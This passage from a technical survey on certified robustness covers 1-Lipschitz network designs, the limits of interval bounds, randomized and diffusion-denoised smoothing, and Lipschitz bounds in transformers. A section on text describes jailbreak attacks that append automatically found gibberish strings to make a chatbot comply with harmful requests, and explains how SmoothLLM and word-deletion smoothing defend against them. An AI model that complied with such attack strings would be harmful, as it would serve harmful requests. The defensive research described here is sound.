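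A designer who wants a provably 1-Lipschitz network therefore has to scale down each layer's weights until the layer has a norm of 1. With two ReLUs, the magnitudes of the slopes on the two sides of zero can then add up to at most 1, but |x| needs a magnitude of 1 on each side. The network can compute |x|/2, or follow |x| closely on one side and stay almost flat on the other.

This weakens the certificates. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of a single score to determine whether |x| is greater than 0.5. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value is a certified radius. The ideal score is |x| − 0.5, which gives 0.4 at x = 0.9, exactly the distance to the boundary at 0.5. The shrunken ReLU network computes |x|/2 − 0.25. It classifies every input correctly, but its certified radius at x = 0.9 is only 0.2.

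Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a network must be linear, however many layers it has, if its layers have spectral norm at most 1, it uses an activation like the ReLU, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The gradient is computed by passing it back through the layers, and no layer can lengthen it, so it can only end with length 1 if every layer preserves its length. A ReLU that is off deletes its part of the gradient, so every ReLU that affects the output must always be on, which makes the network linear. A network with these layers and activations therefore can't compute the absolute value, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but isn't linear. In their experiments, as the Lipschitz limit was tightened, the ReLUs stayed on more of the time and the trained networks became closer to linear.

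### Sorting instead of switching off

The GroupSort activation divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting rearranges the numbers without deleting any, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and outputs the larger number followed by the smaller.

With this activation, two layers of norm 1 compute the absolute value exactly:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). For x = −3, that is about (−2.12, 2.12).
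2. MaxMin puts the larger number first, which gives (2.12, −2.12).
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives 3.

The product rule now gives 1 × 1 = 1, the true constant. Anil and colleagues also proved that when a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be replaced by ones that preserve length in every direction they use, without changing what the network computes. This is a theoretical reason for using orthogonal layers in image classifiers.

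They went on to show that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as one likes, on any bounded range of inputs. The proof adapts a classical theorem and needs two things from a family of 1-Lipschitz functions. The family must contain, for any two inputs, a function that takes any two prescribed values there, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. And whenever it contains two functions, it must also contain their maximum and their minimum. The argument then runs as follows for a target function f:

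- Fix an input x. For every other input y, pick a function from the family that equals f at both x and y. Near y, it can't be far below f.
- Take the maximum of finitely many of these functions, enough to cover all the inputs. The result equals f at x and is nowhere more than a tiny amount below f.
- Do the same for many choices of x, and take the minimum of the results. Each is close to f around its own x, so the minimum is nowhere more than a tiny amount above f either.

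Running two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives their maximum and minimum. The simplest case is the absolute value, which is the maximum of x and −x.

Running networks side by side can break a Lipschitz bound of 1 in Euclidean distance, because two copies of an input together move √2 times as far as one copy. In the maximum norm they move no further. Brau and colleagues point out that the theorem holds in the maximum norm and doesn't transfer directly to the Euclidean certificates most of these classifiers use. One workaround is to measure the input in Euclidean distance and everything inside the network in the maximum norm. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) sets up 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a work on solving equations, uses them to approximate any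 Lipschitz function without exceeding its Lipschitz constant.

The constrained networks that people usually train instead have Euclidean limits on every layer. For these networks, Prach and Lampert (2023) proved that the popular MaxMin activation, and every activation made of only two straight pieces, unnecessarily rules out some functions, even functions of one variable. Their N-activation has three pieces and is provably more expressive, so changing the activation recovers part of what is lost.

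### ReLU networks with a shortcut

ReLUs can also avoid the problem if the layer adds its input back to its output, as the residual layers of many modern networks do. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b)

which are 1-Lipschitz as long as τ is at most 2 divided by the squared spectral norm of W. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. When the ReLU is on, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, and when it is off, the shortcut keeps the slope at 1. The layer reverses the gradient where a plain ReLU layer would have deleted it.

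The same kind of layer can sort. For the input x = (1, 3) and the row W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), Wx is √2. The ReLU leaves this value unchanged, and the layer subtracts (−2, 2) from x to give (3, 1). Because these layers can compute maxima and minima, the argument about families of functions applies again, and Murari and colleagues conclude that the networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

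That theorem leaves the network's first matrix unconstrained and covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall, which is hard to check because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. In practice, developers limit the first matrix's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues note that their theory doesn't show that those networks can approximate everything.

They therefore designed a second version with explicit limits on every part. Its width is only three more than the number of inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network copies the whole input from layer to layer and uses the three extra places for intermediate results. Any function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions, so the network can compute the linear functions one at a time and keep only the running results. But the depth it needs grows with the number of pieces and has no upper limit.

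*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) extends the first of these results to transformers, the architecture of language models. The transformer in the paper takes a query, which is a list of numbers, and a context, which is a collection of any number of such lists. Instead of ordinary attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, it uses a layer that moves the query a limited step away from a weighted average computed from the context. These networks can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a chosen Lipschitz constant in the context. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the context gets longer.

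Building such a network is harder. The step in each attention layer can be at most 2 divided by the largest squared length that the layer's matrix can give any context item. If that length could be 10, the step could be at most 2/100, or 0.02. Furuya and colleagues say the range of inputs reaching each layer is hard to estimate precisely, so the safe step is hard to certify. Their theorem also inherits the condition that whole networks must happen to satisfy the limits.

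### More than one output

All these theorems concern networks with a single output, but a ten-class classifier outputs ten scores, and a language model outputs one for every item in its vocabulary. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs. The single-output proof does not extend to this case because it relies on maxima and minima, and vectors such as (1, 3) and (2, 2) have no natural order. Murari and colleagues approximate functions with several outputs, but the networks they use for this need not be 1-Lipschitz.

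A crude way around the gap is to build a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* does. This multiplies the number of neurons by the number of classes, and guarantees only that the combined network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the number of classes, or about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand.

For classification, the loss is much smaller than these figures suggest. If each class has its own 1-Lipschitz network, each score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the lead of one score over another changes by at most 2. The certified radius is then the lead divided by 2, compared with the lead divided by √2 for a single network that is 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Even with the theoretical question left open, the radius is only about 29% smaller, however many classes there are. But ImageNet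 would need a thousand separate networks, which would be very wasteful because they couldn't share the layers that recognise edges and textures.

### Any boundary, at a price in distance

A 1-Lipschitz network can't approximate every function. For example, x² reaches a slope of 2 between 0 and 1, so any 1-Lipschitz network, however large, is off by at least 0.125 somewhere in that range. This needn't matter in classification, where only the order of the scores counts. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) argues on these grounds that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can represent any decision boundary that ordinary ones can, and that the loss function sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

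If a classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, dividing them all by 1,000 makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz without changing the label it gives any image. For two classes, an even better choice is to use the distance to the decision boundary as the score, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score can't change by more than the input moves, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate is the true distance to the boundary. The earlier score |x| − 0.5 is an example.

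A 1-Lipschitz constraint doesn't stop a classifier from being accurate, and with two classes its certificates can also be tight. The limit on certified accuracy comes from the distance between classes. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some 1-Lipschitz score classifies every image correctly and certifies each one at radius r. If two images from different classes are closer than 2r, no classifier of any design can classify both correctly with a valid certificate of radius r for each.

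The CIFAR-10 results of Chiron and colleagues fit the second part of the argument. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 128 is equivalent to a 1-Lipschitz network whose scores are multiplied by 128 before the loss is computed. Raising the limit from 1 to 128 recovered about 25 of the 30 points of clean accuracy that seemed lost to the constraint, so those points depended on how the loss weighed large margins, which the designer can choose. Limited expressiveness could explain at most some of the remaining 4.4 points, and training difficulties could also explain them. Raising the limit also eliminated nearly all the certified accuracy at 36/255.

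### What interval bounds can capture

Interval bounds, the basis of much certified training, require that a quick calculation with ranges give a good estimate of the network's outputs, however steep the network is. The absolute value is again a problem. If x lies between −1 and 1, each of the two ReLUs returns something between 0 and 1, so the interval calculation puts the sum between 0 and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. The sorting version, which has a perfect Lipschitz bound, does no better, because its interval of −1 to 1 is just as wide. A design can therefore suit one method of proof and not another.

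Adding a third ReLU fixes the bound for this range. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) still equals |x| between −1 and 1, but it caps the output at 1, so the interval is now exactly 0 to 1. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, however, the interval is still 0 to 1, although |x| is at most 0.5.

Adding neurons reduces the error for every input range. A larger network can divide the height of |x| into ten slices of 0.1 and use three ReLUs per slice to compute how much of it |x| fills, capped at 0.1. These ten amounts add up to exactly |x|. The cap removes the interval calculation's overestimate in a full slice, and an empty slice has none. Only one slice can be partly filled from both sides of zero, so the upper bound is at most half a slice, or 0.05, too high. This network uses 30 ReLUs instead of 2, and halving the error doubles the number.

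Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved the general version in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020). For every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function within that tolerance and has interval bounds equally close to the function's true range on every box of inputs. So interval bounds can, in principle, be precise enough to certify an accurate classifier.

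However, they can't be exact. With ten slices, the bound for x between −0.01 and 0.01 is 0.02 when it should be 0.01, and thinner slices only move the error to smaller ranges. No ReLU network can avoid this. For the upper bound to be exact on a small interval left of zero, on one right of zero and on the two combined, some neuron in every layer would need a bound that moves in the same direction by the same amount on both sides. Tracing this requirement back through the layers leads to the input x, which can't meet it because x rises on one side and falls on the other.

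*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that intervals can't prove. The two theorems are compatible because a large enough network can meet any tolerance chosen in advance, but once the network is fixed, there is always a finer true statement that intervals can't prove.

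Tighter bounding methods can be exact for more functions. CROWN and similar methods can bound each ReLU from above with a sloping line. If a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the two lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the upper bound on |x| is exact. But *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) shows that even the tightest method that treats one neuron at a time can't be exact for some simple functions of several variables. For example, the usual network for finding the larger of two numbers computes x + ReLU(y − x). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the sloping line allows a result of up to 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

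These limits apply only to particular fast proof methods. A complete verifier still gets the right answer for networks that compute |x| or the larger of two numbers, but it takes longer. The limits also don't show which bounds are best to train with, since training with tighter bounds has often given worse results.

### Existence, size and training

Knowing that a suitable network exists doesn't make it easy to find. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2022) concludes that, under standard assumptions, no efficient general method can construct networks with precise interval bounds. This is because such a method could quickly turn any network into an equivalent one with precise bounds, and a single pass through the new network would then answer verification questions about the old one that are known to be NP-hard. Developers can still try to train a suitable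 network from scratch using certified training, but success isn't guaranteed.

The networks in such proofs are also enormous. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) includes a standard construction of a ReLU network that comes within ε of any 1-Lipschitz function of D inputs. The number of weights grows at least as fast as (1/ε)ᴰ. An accuracy of 0.1 takes about a thousand weights for three inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The network isn't guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, because the construction bounds its sensitivity only by a factor that grows with D.

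Such numbers describe the worst possible target function, and similar ones apply to ordinary networks, so they don't count specifically against constrained networks. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function, 23 years before AlexNet made them useful for recognising photographs. Nobody could have predicted from that theorem that this would work, or how large the network had to be. The new theorems also don't give the compute multiplier, which depends on how many more neurons a constrained network needs for the functions that matter in practice.

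They are silent about data as well, which was the obstacle in Prach and Lampert's artificial task with the secret rule.

More expressive layers can be harder to train. Sorting a whole layer at once can represent some functions more compactly than sorting in pairs. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two layers with full sorting easily fitted simple test functions that needed several layers with pairwise sorting. But Anil and colleagues found that full sorting is often harder to train. BRONet loses little accuracy by using less general layers, so the expressiveness of individual layers doesn't seem to be what limits today's constrained image classifiers.

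### What remains of the built-in cost

Lipschitz-bounded networks can be simple enough to certify and still draw complicated boundaries. Any ordinary classifier can be rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels, and separate GroupSort networks for each class can approximate the rescaled scores closely enough to give the same labels on any finite set of images on which the scores aren't tied. In principle, then, a constrained network can match an ordinary network's clean accuracy with some finite multiple of its compute, but no theorem rules out that the multiple is far too large to be practical.

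A weaker limit remains, and it comes more from the guarantee than from the network. If a task requires different answers for two inputs that are closer together than twice the guaranteed radius, no network can answer both correctly and keep the guarantee at both, whatever its design or budget. How often this happens depends on the task and on how distance is measured. It should be rare for small changes to photographs and common for text.

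Interval bounds and their tighter relatives also add overhead, because these proof methods cannot be exact and a developer who wants more precision needs a larger network or a slower verifier. In the one-variable example the overhead was modest, at 30 neurons instead of 2. Nobody has established how it grows for the functions that a frontier model computes, and only scaling experiments are likely to show this.

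## Certifying ordinary models by adding random noise

Unlike the designs so far, which restrict the network to prove something about it, randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its size, layers or Lipschitz constant. It leaves the network unchanged and calculates a certificate from the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an input. This makes smoothing the best evidence that a network can have a guarantee without limits on its design.

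### From votes to a radius

Looser versions of the idea already existed when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact radius that a vote justifies. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make noisy copies of the image by adding to every colour value its own random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
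2. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, calculate a value p that the label's true share of the votes exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, certify the label. Otherwise abstain.

The certified radius, in Euclidean distance, is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) says how many standard deviations above the mean a point must lie for a share p of the bell curve to fall below it. If p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so a noise level of 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.16. If p is 0.6, the radius is only 0.13. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand values by eight brightness steps each.

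The formula works because moving the image a little moves the cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. To get a guarantee for any network, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst one that still gives 99% of the votes to the right label. That network has a flat boundary, with all its wrong votes on the side towards which the attacker pushes the image. Even then, a push of length 1 lowers the right label's share from 99% to 63%, and the share reaches 50% at a push of 1.16. Every other network that starts at 99% keeps at least as large a share after the same push. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

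The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share might be only 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed 3.8 times the noise level. At a noise level of 0.5, that cap is about 1.9. It is 1.6 with 10,000 votes and only 2.4 with ten million, so a larger radius requires more noise.

### The vote is itself Lipschitz-bounded

Smoothing limits the sensitivity of the vote, though not of the network itself. Soon after the original result, two groups showed that if each class gets the score Φ⁻¹(its share of the votes), that score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. At a noise level of 0.5, the score can therefore change by at most 2 per unit of distance. A label with 99% of the votes has a score of 2.33 and keeps its majority until the score falls to 0, which takes a distance of at least 1.16, the same radius as before.

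Averaging over the noise therefore gives the smoothed model the same kind of bound that LipNeXt builds into every layer. The original network can have an enormous Lipschitz constant, because the averaging smooths out abrupt changes in its output. But the distance between classes still limits the certificate, as it does for every certification method.

Unlike a 1-Lipschitz network, a smoothed network also has to recognise its inputs through heavy noise, because its answer is a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. At a noise level of 0.5, each colour value typically shifts by about half its full range. The noise in an ImageNet picture then has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radius is about 1. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on such pictures and mostly fail on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their ImageNet network on noisy images, so a company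 would have to retrain a model before certifying it.

### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. The denoiser removes most of the noise from each copy, and the unchanged classifier labels the result. The certificate covers the two networks together and holds even if the denoiser is bad, though the votes are then less consistent and the certified radii smaller.

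Salman and colleagues trained denoisers either to reproduce the clean image or to get the classifier to give the cleaned-up copy the label it gives the original. The second kind of training normally requires access to the classifier's weights, but they found they could train on publicly available stand-in classifiers and then use the denoiser with a classifier they couldn't inspect. They tried this on the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. A customer can therefore certify answers from a company's model without the company's help.

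Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained their ImageNet result without training any models. As the denoiser, they used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing random noise. Diffusion models learn to predict the clean image from a noisy one at many noise levels, as smoothing requires. They chose the model's setting that matched their noise level, ran it once on each noisy copy and passed the result to BEiT, a standard classifier with 305 million parameters.

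Running the diffusion model once worked better than the usual gradual procedure, which adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add details that weren't in the original. In a CIFAR-10 experiment at a noise level of 0.5, a denoiser trained on the full range of noise levels also led to higher accuracy than one trained only on that level (72.3% versus 60.1%).

The table gives ImageNet results in percent. Clean accuracy differs between the two radii when the developers used more noise for the larger one.

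| System | Clean, for radius 0.5 | Certified at 0.5 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, smoothed as it is | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with denoiser, weights hidden (2020) | 56 | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| Same, with denoiser, weights known (2020) | 60 | 33 | 38 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | 67 | 49 | 57 | 37 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT (2022) | 82.8 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
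| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | – | – | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 1, the off-the-shelf combination certifies more than twice as many images as the largest 1-Lipschitz network, which was published four years later. BEiT benefits from training on more data than ImageNet, but the 2019 ResNet-50, which has roughly 25 million parameters and trained on ImageNet alone, still beats LipNeXt by about 15 points. This gap is far larger than the sampling error of about two points from testing on 500 images. At the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, the diffusion method must certify at least the 71.1% it certifies at 0.5.

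On CIFAR-10 the gap is narrower. After fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report 55.8% certified accuracy for their best network at the smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

The 2022 scores are a floor for what smoothing can do today. Much of the later work refines the same recipe:

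- *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) does without the separate classifier, arguing that its quality limits the denoising approach, and uses the diffusion model itself to choose the label.
- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. On MNIST digits at a radius of 1.25 this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.
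- *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lets the denoising adapt to the image, and had the best clean accuracy of the methods it compared on 250 ImageNet pictures, at noise levels from 1 to 2. Its extra denoising steps also add randomness, which spreads out the votes.
- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the model. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at nearly ten times the speed.

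### What the certificate costs

Brau and colleagues name two obstacles to using smoothing in practice, heavy computation and a guarantee that is only probabilistic. Computation is by far the bigger obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, because each of the 100,000 noisy copies needs its own run of the network. At that rate, as *RRISE* (2026) notes, certifying the 50,000 pictures of the standard test collection takes more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies, but their two networks are much larger. They report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Taken literally, that is about four hours per certificate, but it would be about eight minutes if they meant 1.5 seconds per batch. According to Hu and colleagues, most such evaluations stop at 1,000 images because certification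 takes so much computation.

Classifying a picture takes less computation than certifying the answer. With 100 votes, the 2019 network took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of pictures, and 10,000 votes reduced that to 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by altering an image, within its certified radius, until the vote is nearly tied. Abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer but may still be a problem in a car.

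RRISE is designed to avoid the repeated sampling by training another network to predict the vote shares, then calibrating its predictions once on sample images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates" that need less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. Such guarantees are weak against an attacker, who can choose inputs where the certificate is wrong.

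The noise also lowers accuracy. BEiT alone gets 88.6% on ImageNet, but inside the smoothed system it gets 82.8% at a noise level of 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1. Low noise preserves more accuracy but rules out large radii. At a noise level of 0.25, with 10,000 votes, the system can't certify any radius above 0.8. High noise destroys parts of the image that no denoiser can recover, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model then fills the gap with features of some other class. At a radius of 3, their system certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained network. Some research, including *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), looks for ways to avoid using a single noise level for all images.

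The probabilistic guarantee seems a minor drawback by comparison. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. Hu and colleagues think that this rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and say that a lower chance would take many more votes, but going by the formula, a chance of one in a million takes only about twice as many for the same radius. That is probably smaller than the chance of a bug in the certifying software. If the number of votes stays at 100,000, the lower chance reduces the cap on the radius at a noise level of 0.5 from 1.9 to 1.8. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depended on this setting.

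### Other norms in high dimension

Cohen and colleagues proved that with bell-curve noise, if only the vote shares are known, the changes a certificate can cover form exactly a Euclidean ball. A certificate for the maximum norm, which limits the change to each colour value, therefore needs a ball large enough to contain every change within that limit. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so shifting each by 2/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 3.0. At that distance, the best system in Carlini and colleagues' comparison certified less than a quarter of images. A shift of 8/255 is a distance of about 12. Certifying that with 100,000 votes would require a noise level above 3, which is more than three times the range of a colour value.

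A Euclidean radius guarantees only a maximum-norm radius that is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Uniform noise does suit the sum of absolute changes, certifying 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. But for the maximum norm, Greg Yang and colleagues proved in 2020 that no choice of noise avoids this reduction in radius when the certificate uses only vote shares.

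Higher resolution partly makes up for this shrinkage. If a picture has four times as many pixels along each side, every old pixel becomes a block of sixteen, and averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter. The classifier can then tolerate four times the noise, so the Euclidean radius grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The shrinkage hurts most where additional inputs bring new information.

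On small images, smoothing is competitive even in the maximum norm. Changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.43, inside the radius of 0.5 at which Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5%. Kaulen's competition network, trained for exactly this norm, reaches 66.0%, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 83.5% against 91.2% for the smoothed network. At 8/255 the distance grows to 1.74, and the smoothed system falls behind. It certified only 35.5% at a radius of 1, no better than the trained networks' score at 8/255, and it must certify fewer at 1.74.

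### Smoothing for text

For text, the closest equivalent to adding bell-curve noise is random damage, such as deleting words, because words aren't numbers. Suppose a classifier labels requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. The system runs it on many copies of a request, deleting each word independently with a probability of 90%, and the copies vote on the label. If an attacker replaces or adds k words, all of them vanish from a copy with probability 0.9ᵏ. In those copies the classifier receives exactly what it would have received without the attack, so the attack can shift either label's expected share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

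Changing or adding one word shifts the share of copies labeled "harmful" by at most 10 percentage points, three words by at most 27, and six words by at most 47. A request that gets "harmful" from 99% of its copies therefore keeps that label whichever six words the attacker changes or adds. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier. A thousand unanimous votes, one per copy, are enough for this guarantee. If the classifier needs a thousandth of the chatbot's computation, a thousand votes only double the computation needed to answer the request.

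At a 90% deletion rate, the classifier sees only about five words of a 50-word request. The guarantee at that rate cannot cover seven changed words, however many votes are taken. Covering 20 appended words would require deleting more than 96.6% of the words, which leaves about one in thirty. A paraphrase changes most of the words, so the guarantee does not cover it.

A variant replaces words at random with synonyms from a fixed table. The model then receives whole sentences, but the certificate covers only swaps that the table allows. Both versions certify a label chosen by vote, which doesn't work for a chatbot's written answers because two answers to the same question rarely match word for word.

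SmoothLLM, a defence published by Alexander Robey and colleagues in 2023, gets around this by taking a vote on whether the answers break the model's safety rules. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets an answer to each copy. It then checks each answer for a breach of the rules and returns one that agrees with the majority. It is designed to stop attacks that append a string of gibberish, found by automated search, to make the model comply with a harmful request. Changing a few characters usually disables such a string.

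SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the deletion certificate because it assumes that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters change. Nobody can check this assumption for attacks that haven't been invented yet. A persuasive request in plain English may survive a few typos as well as an ordinary message does, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it. Altering the prompts can also make the model's answers worse.

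*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) improves simple next-word predictors by letting words with similar meanings, such as "big" and "enormous", share statistics about what follows them. It proves that contexts with similar numerical representations have similar next-word probabilities, provided that the language process satisfies a Lipschitz condition, and it measures how well the models predict text. Despite its name, the method is not a defence of the kind described above, and the results include no attacker and no certified radius.

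### How much of the cost smoothing avoids

For photographs and small Euclidean changes, smoothing comes close to making the guarantee independent of the network's design. At a noise level of 0.25, the smoothed system's clean accuracy is 5.8 points below BEiT's, while that of the largest 1-Lipschitz network is more than 30 points below. Smoothing also improves as ordinary models do, because anyone can put a stronger classifier or denoiser into the same procedure as soon as it appears and certify the result. Between 2019 and 2022, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 71%, and the last gain came from better public models, without new training.

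The extra compute moved from training to use. The number of votes depends on the noise, the radius and the confidence, not on the size of the network, so the compute multiplier doesn't grow with scale. It is around 100 for an answer and 10,000 or more for a certificate. An auditor could supply that much compute to certify a sample of a model's decisions once a year, but a company that has to certify every answer probably couldn't, at least for its largest models.

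The approach also requires inputs that survive heavy noise and a denoiser that can accurately recover them. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) calls denoised smoothing a strong design where an accurate denoiser exists for the task. Photographs meet both conditions because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Text, program code and mathematical proofs repeat far less of it. Frontier models work mainly with such inputs, and they produce long texts rather than one label out of a thousand. Smoothing could make a classifier that screens requests to the model robust to a handful of changed words, but nothing comparable yet exists for the model's answers.

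## Lipschitz bounds in transformers and language models

Randomized smoothing gives no guarantee about what a language model writes, so researchers have tried to bound the model's own sensitivity. Language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers, which pass information between tokens, alternate with small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The model then scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A Lipschitz bound would limit how much these scores can change when the embeddings change.

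### Why a standard transformer has no useful bound

An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. It turns each token's embedding into a query, a key and a value. To find the weights for one token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values.

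Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number (0, 10 and −10), which the layer uses unchanged as queries, keys and values. The first token's scores are all zero, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is 0. If the first token moves to 0.01, its scores become 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1. The weights shift slightly towards 10 and the output becomes 0.67, so the layer has magnified the change 67 times. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the same change produces an output of about 57.5, a magnification of about 5,750 times.

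No single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs to standard attention, because the factor by which it can amplify a change in its input keeps growing with the size of the tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in 2021. The growth comes from multiplying queries by keys, which are both computed from the same input. The softmax is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output never changes by more than half as much as its input.

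*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed size, as they do in practice because a vocabulary has finitely many tokens. But a developer would need to prove a size limit at every attention layer. Most transformers control the size with layer normalization, which subtracts the average from each token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This division is very sensitive to small changes when the numbers are nearly equal. For example, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), magnifying the difference between them a thousandfold.

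Residual connections, which add each block's input back to its output, also raise the bound. If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, for example when the block returns its input unchanged. A transformer with 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs has 24 residual connections, so even if every block had a constant of 1, the bound for the whole network would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

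### Replacing the unbounded parts

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example, the tokens 10 and −10 then get scores of about −100 and weights of practically zero, so the first token's output stays at about 0.01. A distant token's weight shrinks much faster than its value grows. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting Lipschitz bound gets worse as the text gets longer.

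LipsFormer, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023 for image transformers, computes attention scores from the cosine of the angle between query and key, which stays between −1 and 1 whatever the vectors' lengths. It also drops the division from layer normalization and scales down each block's output before adding it to the input. But it does not limit the weight matrices during training, so developers can't choose a bound in advance.

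The cosine also requires dividing by the vectors' lengths, so LipsFormer adds a small constant ε to keep the result finite near zero. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025) found that the official code sets ε to 0, which may make a finite bound impossible. They used 10⁻⁶ instead. LipsFormer's bound for an attention layer contains a factor of 1/√ε, which is then 1,000. With their other settings, one term of the bound for a single layer is about 390 million times the norm of the key matrix.

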